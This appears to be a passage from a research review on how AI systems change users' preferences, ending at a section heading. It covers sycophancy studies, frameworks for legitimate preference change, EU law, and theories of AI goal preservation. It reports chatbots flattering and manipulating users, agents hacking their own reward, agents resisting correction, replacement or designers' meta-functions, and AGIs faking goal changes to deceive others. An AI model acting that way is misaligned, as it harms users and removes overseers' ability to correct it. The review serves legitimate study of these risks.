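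OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

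OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and neither account reports a test in which the company removed only the thumbs signal. The episode is therefore good evidence that a commercial developer trained on users' approval and got a more sycophantic model, but weaker evidence about how much the ratings contributed. It also provides no evidence that users changed, because OpenAI reported no measurements of their beliefs or preferences.

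OpenAI's checks before release failed in a way that fits the experiment by Williams and colleagues. Its automated evaluations looked good, and none of its release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If agreeable answers earn approval during training, they are likely also to earn it in a trial that measures approval.

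OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Whether this helps depends on how it measures satisfaction. A user may rate a flattering answer lower after a month, once its advice has gone wrong. But if OpenAI measures how often people return, a longer horizon may reward dependence, such as the addictive use Carroll and colleagues warned about.

### What agreement does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how a chatbot's agreement affects people. They first compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

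The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read an AI-written answer that either sided with them or told them they were wrong. One of these also varied how warm and human the answer sounded, and the other whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past in eight rounds of live chat. Afterwards they rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

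| Experiment | Participants | Effect of the agreeable AI on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying tone | 804 | +2.07 points (about 62%) | −1.34 points (about 28%) |
| Imagined dispute, varying supposed author | 801 | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Neither the tone nor the supposed author significantly changed these effects. The live chat was the most realistic of the three and had the smallest effects.

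These figures come from comparing two AIs that took opposite sides. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint of the same title that they instructed the agreeable version of GPT-4o to treat the participant's actions as justified and the other version to treat them as unjustified. There was no control group that talked to a neutral model or to no one. Some of the one-point difference in the live chat may therefore come from the critical AI making people doubt themselves, but we can't tell how much from this experiment.

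Participants also preferred the agreeable AI. In the live chat, they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. This supports the premise that people rate agreement more highly, which Williams and colleagues had to simulate. However, the difference was modest, and the AI was instructed to be agreeable rather than trained on those ratings.

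The experiments therefore measured the rating and a belief about who was right, but they don't clearly show a change in what people want. Someone who thinks he did nothing wrong has less reason to apologise, even if he cares about the relationship as much as before. Researchers could separate a change in belief from a change in what he wants by asking him about another quarrel in which he accepts that he was at fault. Wanting to use the AI again is closer to a preference, but it may only reflect a new belief that the AI gave good advice. Participants answered these questions in the same session, so the answers can't show whether any effect lasted.

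### Signs of change in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), several of them at Anthropic, looked for harm in ordinary conversations with the company's Claude models. They used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for any that might lead someone to form a false picture of reality, make value judgements that weren't authentically their own, or act against their values. They call each of these a form of "disempowerment".

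Severe potential for distorting reality was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1 in 1,300. In a typical case, the AI confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy against them. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software. People also rated a set of conversations, and over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of theirs on a four-level scale. That is accurate enough for a broad picture, but the exact rates remain uncertain.

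In fewer conversations, users seemed to have already been harmed. They had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations (about 720). In another 0.018% (about 270), they had acted against their own values, for example by sending an AI-drafted message that they later regretted because it didn't sound like them. The researchers found no users in the sample who had adopted a value judgement that conflicted with their own values. They consider these figures a likely lower bound, because they saw each conversation separately and many people never come back to report a regret.

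This is evidence of changed beliefs, but it can't establish that Claude caused the change, because many of the users already held the belief and were looking for confirmation. The study is also poorly suited to detecting changed preferences, because it uses a person's own values as the standard. If months of conversation changed those values, the person's new judgements would match them, and the framework would not detect a problem. Sharma and colleagues define values as guiding principles that hold across situations, so detecting a change would require following the same person over time.

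The study also examined over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, as did those in which users had adopted a false belief. Conversations in which users had acted or judged against their own values got a much lower share, probably because the signs of this often include regret. User ratings can therefore reflect harm that the user notices before rating, but not a false belief that the user still holds.

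These ratings don't necessarily carry over directly into a model's behaviour. In another test, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. A standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, then chose the best one. Choosing among more answers barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. A preference model may therefore be less biased towards such replies than users' thumbs-ups are, but this one did little to reduce them.

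### Looking for a lasting change in preferences

None of this research shows a lasting change in what people want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) comes closer, because it measures a choice between an AI and a human. In two of its experiments, people who had shared their emotions with an AI were significantly more likely to choose an AI for the next such conversation. They chose straight after the first conversation, so the researchers caution that the effect may only reflect what was fresh in participants' minds.

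To address this, they designed a month-long experiment with OpenAI in which participants talked to an AI every day and were randomly assigned to personal topics, other topics or open-ended conversation. Comparing these groups can show whether the content of the conversations affects people's later preferences. As with the feed experiments, researchers would also need a later test to show that a shift lasts.

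*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week, 12-session study whose main finding is stated in the title. Stigler and Becker could describe the extra effort as a rise in the hidden price of talking to people, with tastes unchanged. The loss of satisfaction is harder to explain that way, unless people are now comparing their friends with something they find better.

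The researchers also asked participants each week how much they preferred their particular chatbot to people. At the start of the study, the question had been about AI chatbots in general, so the researchers didn't treat the two as measures of the same thing. Differences between the groups can still show an effect of sycophancy, but subtracting a person's first answer from a later one wouldn't show how much that person's preference had changed.

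## Proposals for telling acceptable preference change from manipulation

Once a model lets people's preferences change, someone has to decide which changes are acceptable. The eight formal objectives for DR-MDPs showed that a person's scores aren't enough to decide this. Researchers have since also considered what people want to want, how a change comes about, the role an AI system plays, and limits on how much it may change someone's preferences.

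Suppose a woman asks a health assistant to help her keep to a diet, and three months later she no longer wants to diet. The assistant may have correctly told her that her weight was already healthy, and she gradually came to care less about being thin. It may have praised her for skipping the diet, because its developer trained it on users' ratings and praise earned higher ratings than reminders did. Or she may have lost interest as she would have without an assistant. Her final preference is the same in all three cases, so a rule that separates them has to use other information.

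### Preferences about preferences

In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) called for a new field, "Preference Science", to study how AI systems change what people want. Designers of nudges often defend them by saying they influence behaviour without removing options. That defence is weaker if the new behaviour then creates new preferences.

One causal framework has four parts: preference, behaviour, capability (a person's physical and mental skills) and choice architecture (the physical and social environment in which people act). Choice architecture affects the other three. Capability affects preference, because people tend to like what they find easy. Behaviour affects each of the other parts and is affected by them. For example, if an app makes logging meals tedious, a dieter may log fewer of them, and so get worse at judging portions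 and come to dislike dieting. The framework describes routes like this one, but it includes no estimate of how strong they are and no test for which are acceptable.

The framework adapts a model from behavioural science that explains behaviour by capability, opportunity and motivation. Franklin and colleagues want contributions from psychology, cognitive science, computer science, marketing, economics, philosophy and law. From economics they take revealed preference, bounded rationality and the literature on nudges, but they don't cite Bowles, Elster or Stigler and Becker. They also define a preference more broadly than Bowles does, as any mental process, conscious or not, that makes someone like or dislike something. Unlike Bowles, they count beliefs about an action's consequences as motives.

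One proposal is to judge a change by two other kinds of preference. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, such as the wish to be rid of a racist instinct. A "preference-change preference" is about how one's preferences form. For example, someone may welcome a change that comes from learning but object to the same change if subliminal messages caused it, because they could not understand why they had the new preference.

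In many theories, a person's real interests are what she would want after calm reflection with full information. Franklin and colleagues reply that this standard is itself a meta-preference, since some people feel their true preferences show in emotional moments.

The dieter presumably wanted at first to keep wanting her diet, so all three changes go against that meta-preference. Her preference-change preferences probably allow changes caused by information but not those caused by flattery. The two tests therefore give different results for the informed dieter, unless she originally wanted to want the diet only as long as it was good for her. The paper warns that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, but gives no way to weigh them.

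An AI system can also change meta-preferences. If the flattering assistant persuades the woman that people shouldn't try to control their appetites, she will endorse the change in her preferences. A designer could judge the change by the meta-preferences she had at the start, but this favours her earlier self, as optimising for initial reward does.

### Staying in control of the change

*The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts by Nora Ammann, centers on the claim that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate value change. It gives the two dangers equal weight.

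Ammann borrows "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes a proper procedure rather than a good result. A person whose values change also acquires a new standard for judging the result, so Ammann judges the process instead. She asks how far the person determined the change themselves, and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it.

She illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley's video feed fills with jazz. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate. Finley's is in between, because the feed serves the company's interests and may encourage compulsive viewing, but doesn't coerce anyone.

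The risk of illegitimate preference change comes largely from systems that can both predict and influence what people want. An assistant might improve its predictions by narrowing someone's tastes until he always asks for a burger and fries. One reader objected in the comments that a system can also gain by making people less predictable.

Ammann explains the danger of blocking legitimate change by building on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of "value collapse". When people turn a value into a number, they tend to notice what the number captures and overlook the rest, which makes it harder for them to discover that it left out something they care about. Her examples include step counts, body mass index and calories burnt. A diet app could therefore keep its user counting calories for years without her noticing that she would rather be strong, or eat with her family. The app would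 produce something like reward lock-in without directly resisting a change.

By Ammann's criterion, the informed dieter's change is legitimate, since she could check the facts and disagree. The drifting dieter's change is too, and an assistant that kept pulling her back might wrongly block it. The flattered dieter is a harder case, because she could have closed the app any day but had no reason to if she didn't know the praise was changing her.

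One reader of the posts described a case in which the two parts of the criterion conflict. A person is paid a million dollars to take a pill that makes him slightly more like a murderer, and so more willing to take the next pill. Someone who foresees this might sign an agreement restricting what his future self may do. He makes the agreement freely, but it works only by removing his future self's power to change course. The reader was unsure whether this was legitimate.

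The dieter could do the same by telling the assistant to ignore any request to stop during the first three months. If she asks to stop after two months, the assistant can either refuse, which overrides what she now wants, or comply, which makes her commitment worthless.

Another reader compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. A person might endorse such a change beforehand and later, when better informed, even though nobody could have stopped it midway. Ammann saw the appeal of this argument but doubted that everyone has a single better-informed self to consult. She accepted that her test would sometimes forbid good changes, such as pressing a button that makes everyone peaceful, because she thought abandoning the test risked much worse outcomes. Her position is reasonable for large, irreversible changes but less convincing for diets, where people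 may want help because they expect to feel like quitting.

### What a good assistant would do

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so preferences are evidence about what matters to someone, not the final standard. They accept satisfying preferences as an aim only for AI systems with narrow uses. Their work overlaps with other research on preference change, since Franklin and Ashton also co-wrote the paper and Carroll led the work on DR-MDPs.

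Designers can deal with some preference change, such as the informed dieter's, by aiming for what a person would want if she knew more. This doesn't help when her informed preferences themselves change, whether through drift, deliberate choice, a transformative experience, or adaptation to an oppressive or addictive environment. In those cases the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones.

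Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have stakeholders negotiate standards suited to each system's social role, then align the system with those standards. They think developers already do something like this with RLHF. Annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally like it, so their comparisons are data about a standard. This argument fits paid annotators better than users who press a thumbs-up button.

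The standard for a general-purpose system is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know exactly what a person wants. When options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice but leaves the decision to her. It puts her deeper values ahead of passing requests when the two conflict, and lets those values change through exploration, reflection, choice or drift. It doesn't manipulate her or help her harm others.

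A good assistant would tell the dieter that her weight was healthy, but it would not flatter her into giving up her diet, even if she rated the flattery highly. If she drifted from the diet, it might ask once whether her reasons had changed and then accept her answer.

Roles also add information that the DR-MDP left out. Bob and Diana had identical scores, but Diana hired a trainer to push her, while Bob never gave an AI permission to push him toward conspiracy theories. Likewise, an assistant for people with diabetes may have a duty to be more persistent about diet than a general chatbot, even if the users' preferences change in the same way.

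The proposal still depends on the distinction it was meant to help with, because an assistant that allows "normatively acceptable" change and avoids manipulation needs some account of both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, citing Ammann, acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate from illegitimate change. Specifying a role narrows the question and identifies who should help answer it. The answer could still be bad, for instance if a company defined a companion app's role so that encouraging dependence counted as doing the job well.

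### Limits on how far an AI may move someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, return to a formal model. As in a DR-MDP, the AI can influence a person's preferences θₜ. They also model her beliefs bₜ separately, and distinguish the AI's actions aₜ from the interaction design mₜ, meaning how the system presents information, frames options and asks for input. With xₜ for the state of the world, the model is

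(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

The preferences come in four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity, and values. The AI tries to maximise an estimate of the user's well-being, subject to five constraints. Kanwal and Tran call these constraints "meta-preferences", a term they take from Franklin and colleagues, but here the term refers to rules for the AI, not preferences that a particular user holds.

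| Constraint | What it requires | The flattered dieter |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limited conflict between layers of preference | May pass, because her diet no longer conflicts with her taste for cake |
| Reflective endorsement | Limited dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by her final preferences | Passes if the flattery worked |
| Bounded influence | Preferences that stay near those she would have had under a baseline policy | Fails if the limit is tight enough |
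| Epistemic integrity | No expected increase in factual errors that shape her preferences | Fails if the assistant misled her about diets, but may pass if it only praised her |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | More protection for her future options when the AI is less sure what she wants | Depends on how easily she could take up the diet again |

Bounded influence is the main protection against flattery that contains no false claims. It requires Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B, where Δ(t) is the distance at time t between the user's expected preferences under the AI's policy and under the baseline, and B is the limit on the sum of these distances.

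Suppose we measure her wish to diet each week on a scale from 0 to 10 and set the allowance B at 10. Flattery that leaves her 1, 2, 3 and 4 points below the baseline in successive weeks uses up the allowance in four weeks. But if accurate information permanently lowers her wish by just 1 point, that change uses 1 point every week and exceeds the allowance in the eleventh week. Over a long enough period, a fixed allowance rules out any lasting change of constant size, however welcome. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit the speed of change, but their formula caps the distance from the baseline at each moment, so it allows a sudden change that is small enough.

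The baseline can be something other than inaction, and they suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor. They acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when someone is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. They also leave designers to choose the baseline, the limits and the measures of distance, so the framework can't yet be used to judge any real assistant.

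They take much of their picture of a person from economics, including research on present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards, and models that divide a person into a short-term and a long-term self. They also cite models of temptation and commitment, which apply directly to the dieter who wants to limit her own future choices, and identity economics, in which people's self-image is part of their utility. They draw on research on decision-making for the idea that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it.

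Kanwal and Tran say that alignment researchers can build on these models, but they use none of the models' equations in their constraints and leave θ as an abstract variable. They do more than cite economics in passing, but they borrow less from it than Carroll's 2022 study, which adapted an economic model to simulate its users. Most of what they borrow concerns conflict within a person, whereas Bowles was interested in how institutions form people's preferences.

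### What EU law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI. Franklin and colleagues cited a 2021 draft as recognition that it matters how preferences form. That draft covered subliminal techniques that distort a person's behaviour and cause physical or psychological harm.

The final text, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, has applied since 2 February 2025. Point (a) covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that all of these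 conditions must be met. Point (b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with the same conditions on distorted behaviour and significant harm.

Neither point mentions preferences. The law covers a change of preference only if it leads to distorted behaviour and significant harm. Point (a) might apply if the flattered dieter has diabetes and gives up a diet she medically needs, but probably not if her weight was healthy all along. A system that tricks someone into one ruinous purchase could be illegal without changing any preference, because serious damage to financial interests counts as harm under the recital quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

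The wording doesn't fit slow changes in preferences well. After months of flattery, the woman may know all the relevant facts and decide according to what she now wants. A regulator would have to show that the assistant impaired her ability to make an informed decision, even though it mainly changed her preferences.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban on manipulative techniques applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. It could therefore cover chatbots that learn flattery from user ratings, though the Act's word "purposefully" may leave room for dispute. Point (b), which bans exploiting certain vulnerabilities, doesn't list gullibility or attachment to a chatbot, the traits that identified susceptible users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

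### The AI's own values

Article 5 regulates how people market and use AI systems, whatever values those systems have. Preference Science doesn't cover an AI's values either, because all the preferences, behaviour and capabilities in its framework belong to humans. In Kanwal and Tran's model, only the human has a θ. The AI's objective is always to improve the human's well-being as the AI estimates it, and the model doesn't cover how training would give the AI that objective.

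Ammann's criterion likewise concerns people and societies, but commenters on her posts also discussed the values of AI systems. One reader pointed out that anyone who builds an AI system is already making some choice about how to influence what it values. Another described value change as a form of self-modification, said researchers had already studied this a fair amount in artificial agents, and suggested shifting that research towards human agency.

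Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say the most about an AI's own preferences. They dispute the common assumption that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, and argue that developers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a task but don't form a single utility function. They also recommend mechanistic, economic or evolutionary analyses of AI behaviour. But their argument is about which preferences developers should give an AI, and they don't model how training or competition would produce them.

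## Theories of an AI agent that could change its own goals

Well before developers began training chatbots on users' ratings, theorists asked whether an advanced AI would change its own goals. Most concluded that it would not, and their models usually held the AI's goals fixed.

One reason AI researchers studied users' changing preferences more than an AI's own changing goals is that they took their model of an agent from economics. Naudé (2023) explains their adoption of expected utility theory in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*. In this theory, an agent has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and it picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. The theory describes how to act on a utility function but not where the function comes from.

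Theorists also had in mind a machine with a utility function. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, for example, explicitly sets aside the reinforcement learning agents of its day and considers a future AI whose utility function encodes the value of states of the world. The goal of such a machine is a component that somebody has to specify correctly, so there is little reason to ask how experience formed it.

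There was also an argument that an AI's goals would stay fixed even if it could rewrite them.

### The goal-preservation argument

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all self-improving AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He explained his reasoning in a 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009).

He first argues that such systems will come to have clear utility functions. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, wasting time and energy, and others can exploit it with bets that it accepts but is sure to lose. According to a theorem from microeconomics, an agent avoids such exploitation only if it behaves as though it maximises expected utility. A self-improving AI would therefore remove these inconsistencies and state its goals clearly so that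 later versions of itself served them.

This step already changes the traveller's preferences, and the theorem doesn't determine the result. The traveller can become consistent by dropping any one of its three preferences, and each choice makes a different city its favourite.

The goal-preservation argument then has four premises:

1. The agent chooses actions by their expected results, scored by its present utility function u.
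2. It could replace u with another function, v.
3. It foresees that after the switch it would act to increase v.
4. Acting to increase v would produce less u than acting to increase u.

The agent judges a switch by its current utility function, u, and expects to do worse by switching, so it keeps u. For example, suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips has enough wire for 100 paperclips or 100 thumbtacks. Changing its goal to making thumbtacks would result in no paperclips instead of 100. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) calls the utility function the most precious part of a system.

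The last premise is nearly true by definition, because no behaviour can produce more u than the behaviour that maximises u. But it assumes that the switch matters only through the agent's own later actions. Omohundro lists three exceptions. An agent might have a goal that refers to its own utility function, or it might save valuable storage by deleting part of the function. It might also deter potential attackers by adding a desire for revenge and showing it to them. He credits this last case to Carl Shulman, and it resembles Güth's result about people with an incentive to retaliate.

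### Three ways to score a change of goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned the argument into theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In their model, each action consists of what the agent does in the world and which utility function it will have at the next step. The agent can choose any utility function in the available set.

The paper's example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. Whether the AI uses the command depends on how it scores the future, and the paper compares three kinds of agent that do this differently.

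A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function but predicts that changing itself won't change how it acts. A "realistic" agent also uses its current utility function, but correctly predicts how the change would affect its behaviour.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI earns an average of 0.5 per step by playing well. If it used the command, it would stop caring about chess and earn 0.1 per step by the original standard. With a discount factor of 0.9, the three agents would value their options like this:

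| Agent | Keep the chess goal | Set utility to 1 | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | May do either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Keeps its goal |

The realistic agent's 1.4 consists of 0.5 for the present move, which it can still play well, and 0.9 for everything afterwards.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent always does best by changing its utility function to one that always gives the maximum value, and that an ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later version of it will also act optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise. The agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for instance to compute faster. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy avoids self-modification,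 whereas the theorem about realistic agents covers every optimal policy.

An agent therefore needs more than intelligence to preserve its goals. It must foresee the effects of changing itself and judge them by its current goals. The hedonistic agent closely resembles an AI that maximises a user's real-time reward, because both can gain by changing the standard they are scored by. The realistic agent resembles an AI that serves a user's initial preferences, and it has a similar problem with lock-in. It will resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong utility function, and it will prefer to stop learning if they meant the function to improve as the agent learned.

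The theorems also assume that an agent's changes to itself affect what it observes only through its later actions. This excludes Shulman's case, in which an attacker sees the agent's new desire for revenge and backs off, though Everitt and colleagues describe the assumption as mainly technical.

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws on the economics of contracts. A complete contract specifies what a worker receives for every action in every circumstance. Economists and legal scholars consider such contracts usually impossible, because people can't foresee every circumstance, describe it clearly, or prove to a court that it occurred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons, so designers should expect and plan for errors in them.

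Economists have worked out how to design incentives when part of a job is hard to measure. For example, a school that pays teachers by test results may get more test preparation and less teaching of creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so it may do better to pay a fixed salary. Similarly, the designer of a self-driving car may need to reward speed less than would otherwise be best, because a strong reward for speed could make the car cooperate less with other drivers, and cooperation is hard to reward reliably.

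Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that the comparison is limited, because workers bring their own utility functions to the job, whereas an AI's goal "is set by the human designer". With an AI, a conflict of interest arises only because the stated reward differs from what people value. They call an AI "weakly strategic" if it only does well on its stated reward at people's expense, and "strongly strategic" if it might also rewrite its reward function, alter its hardware or manipulate people.

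Designers who want to change the goal of a strongly strategic AI have to renegotiate with it. Suppose the AI expects 100 points of its original reward if it carries on, and 60 if its designers replace the reward function. It will resist unless they offer it something worth at least 40 points under the original function. The original function therefore determines how much the designers must offer to replace it, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest designing it with this in mind. An AI that is uncertain about its reward function may welcome human input as information about that function.

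In this account, the reward can change over time, but the designers supply both the old and the new versions. The economics explains how to motivate agents whose preferences are already given, but not how training on a reward function leads a system to have one disposition rather than another.

Their discussion of social norms comes closer to that question. A worker paid to carry boxes walks around a vase that the contract never mentioned, partly because she could lose money or her reputation if she broke it, and partly because she would feel guilty. Bowles would count that sense of guilt among her preferences, and institutions may have helped form it. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can work out what the surrounding norms require. They don't propose to give an AI a community's particular values, which they think is as impossible as writing a complete contract.

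### Changing goals to be believed

Häggström looked for weaknesses in the wider theory in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018). In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström took up the exception that Omohundro had treated as an odd case. They noted that economists usually assume utility functions are exogenous, but argued that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) might want to rewrite its own.

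Three proposed conditions probably account for most cases in which an AGI would want to change its own utility function. The AGI expects the change to leave it better off as measured by its old utility function, it cares how others will treat it, and those others can at least partly observe its utility function.

In their main example, Alice can be nice or mean to an AGI that promises to reward her for being nice. They give no payoffs, so suppose that the AGI cares only about paperclips and that the results are as follows:

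| Outcome | Paperclips | Alice's payoff | AGI's score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is mean | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Alice is nice and gets her reward | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Alice is nice and gets nothing | 10 | 0 | 5 |

If Alice were nice, the original AGI would break its promise, because that would get it 10 paperclips instead of 6. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the AGI gets 2. Suppose instead that Alice sees the AGI change its goals to include a 5-point penalty for breaking its word. Keeping the promise then scores 6 and breaking it scores 5, so the AGI keeps its promise, and Alice is nice. The AGI gets 6 paperclips instead of 2, which is better even by its original goals.

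This works only if Alice believes the change is real. If she gives that a probability of q, being nice is worth 4q to her and being mean is worth 2, so she is nice only when q is above one half. The AGI also has a reason to fake the change. A convincing fake would earn it 10 paperclips minus those it uses up in faking, so a real change is better only if faking uses up more than 4. Miller and colleagues therefore expect many AGIs to make their goals easier to inspect, and other agents to look for evidence that is hard to fake.

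An AGI could try to rely on its reputation instead of changing its goals. Miller and colleagues argue that the power to change goals makes reputation less useful, because an AGI that broke a promise could repair the damage by visibly changing its utility function afterwards. It would therefore have less to lose by breaking its word. They don't explore the possibility that an agent with unchanged goals might keep its promises because it reasons differently about decisions.

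An AGI also wouldn't necessarily make itself honest in every situation. Suppose it defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. It loses nothing if an attacker leaves the castle alone, 2 if the attacker raids the fields and 10 if the attacker destroys the castle. An AGI that can't lie will say the castle is strong whenever that is true, so its silence reveals weakness. The attacker then leaves a strong castle alone and destroys a weak one, and the AGI loses 5 on average. If everyone knows that the AGI can lie, the attacker learns nothing from what it says and only raids the fields, so the AGI loses 2.

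Repeated changes can also lead an agent to choose an outcome that is very bad by its original goal. Imagine that a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a utility function that gives equal weight to both products. A third AGI then threatens war unless they help it make thumbtacks and get rid of paperclips. If war would leave 10 of each product, and giving in would leave 40 thumbtacks and no paperclips, war scores 10 and giving in scores 20 on their shared utility function. They give in, and the paperclip maximiser has voluntarily reached the worst result by its original goal. To avoid this, it could have made its first change on the condition that it would never accept a later one that was worse by its original utility function.

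Miller and colleagues present this as a challenge only to a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal in any environment. A smarter AGI would understand more game theory and so choose different changes to its goals. But an AGI with nothing to fear from others would have no strategic reason to change them. If many AGIs with the same technology struggle to survive and don't coordinate, Miller and colleagues expect the survivors to give up almost all of their original goals. That prediction rests on both selection among competing systems and each agent's choices.

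Miller and colleagues' disagreement with Everitt and colleagues depends on whether others can respond to the agent's change of goals itself. If nobody can see inside the agent, the goal-preservation argument holds, but if others can read its goals, it may gain by changing them. In both cases, the agent judges the change by its present utility function. The AGI's later goals are therefore endogenous, because they depend on the agents around it, but Miller and colleagues still take its first goal as given.

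### Designing how goals develop

*Alignment as a Dynamic Process*, a 2022 workshop paper, rejects the assumption of fixed goals more directly. It states that most learning AI systems have "exogenously given and fixed aims", and that alignment research has assumed the same of any future AGI that could threaten humanity's survival. The paper argues that the aims of such an AGI would, with substantial probability, change fundamentally during its lifetime. Designers would then need a "meta-function" to guide the developing aims to an equilibrium where the system's behaviour fits human values.

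In the notation for endogenous preferences, designers would choose the rule f that changes θ, instead of θ itself. Without public music, the music listener's taste settles towards 4 whether it starts at 2 or at 20, so anyone who wanted to influence her long-run taste would have to change the rule. The same is true of an AI whose aims converge in this way. But stable aims aren't necessarily good, and the designers would have to know f well enough to predict what aims it would produce.

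A realistic agent would also resist the meta-function. If its present aim is 20 and it foresees that the meta-function will change that aim to 4, it will judge the outcome by its present aim and try to switch the meta-function off. Everitt and colleagues found the same problem with learned utility functions. The proposal therefore requires agents that can't interfere with their own development or have no incentive to.

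Other writers use similar terms for changes in human preferences. In the forum post *Static vs dynamic alignment*, a dynamically aligned AI is one that adapts to people's current desires instead of those they had when it was trained. In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) criticise static representations of human preferences.

### Choosing a goal and acquiring one in training

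An agent that rewrites its utility function already has a goal by which to judge the new one. By contrast, when an algorithm adjusts a neural network in training to raise its score, the network doesn't have to evaluate or approve the change. Everitt and colleagues don't count ordinary learning as self-modification. In their framework, a Q-learning agent follows a single policy throughout, even though its response to a given situation changes with experience.

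Goal preservation could matter during training only if a system has goals that extend beyond its present task, understands that training may change them, and can influence the result. Some experiments on current language models have found behaviour that looks like resistance to changes in their values, though the results depend heavily on the model and the set-up. If such resistance were strong, goals a system acquired early might last longer than we would expect from the training process alone.

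The argument still wouldn't explain why the system acquired those goals. Like an agent that had Bob's scores, the system would protect whichever goals it had first. To explain why it acquired them, researchers need a model of how training forms goals, or of how selection favours some systems over others.

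## Economic models in which selection shapes an AI agent's dispositions

Selection can change what AI systems tend to do even if no system changes its own goals. When people copy some systems more than others, the dispositions of those systems spread, whether or not anyone intends it. A few economists have modelled this process with tools from research on how preferences evolve.

### Hendrycks's argument and a request for a model

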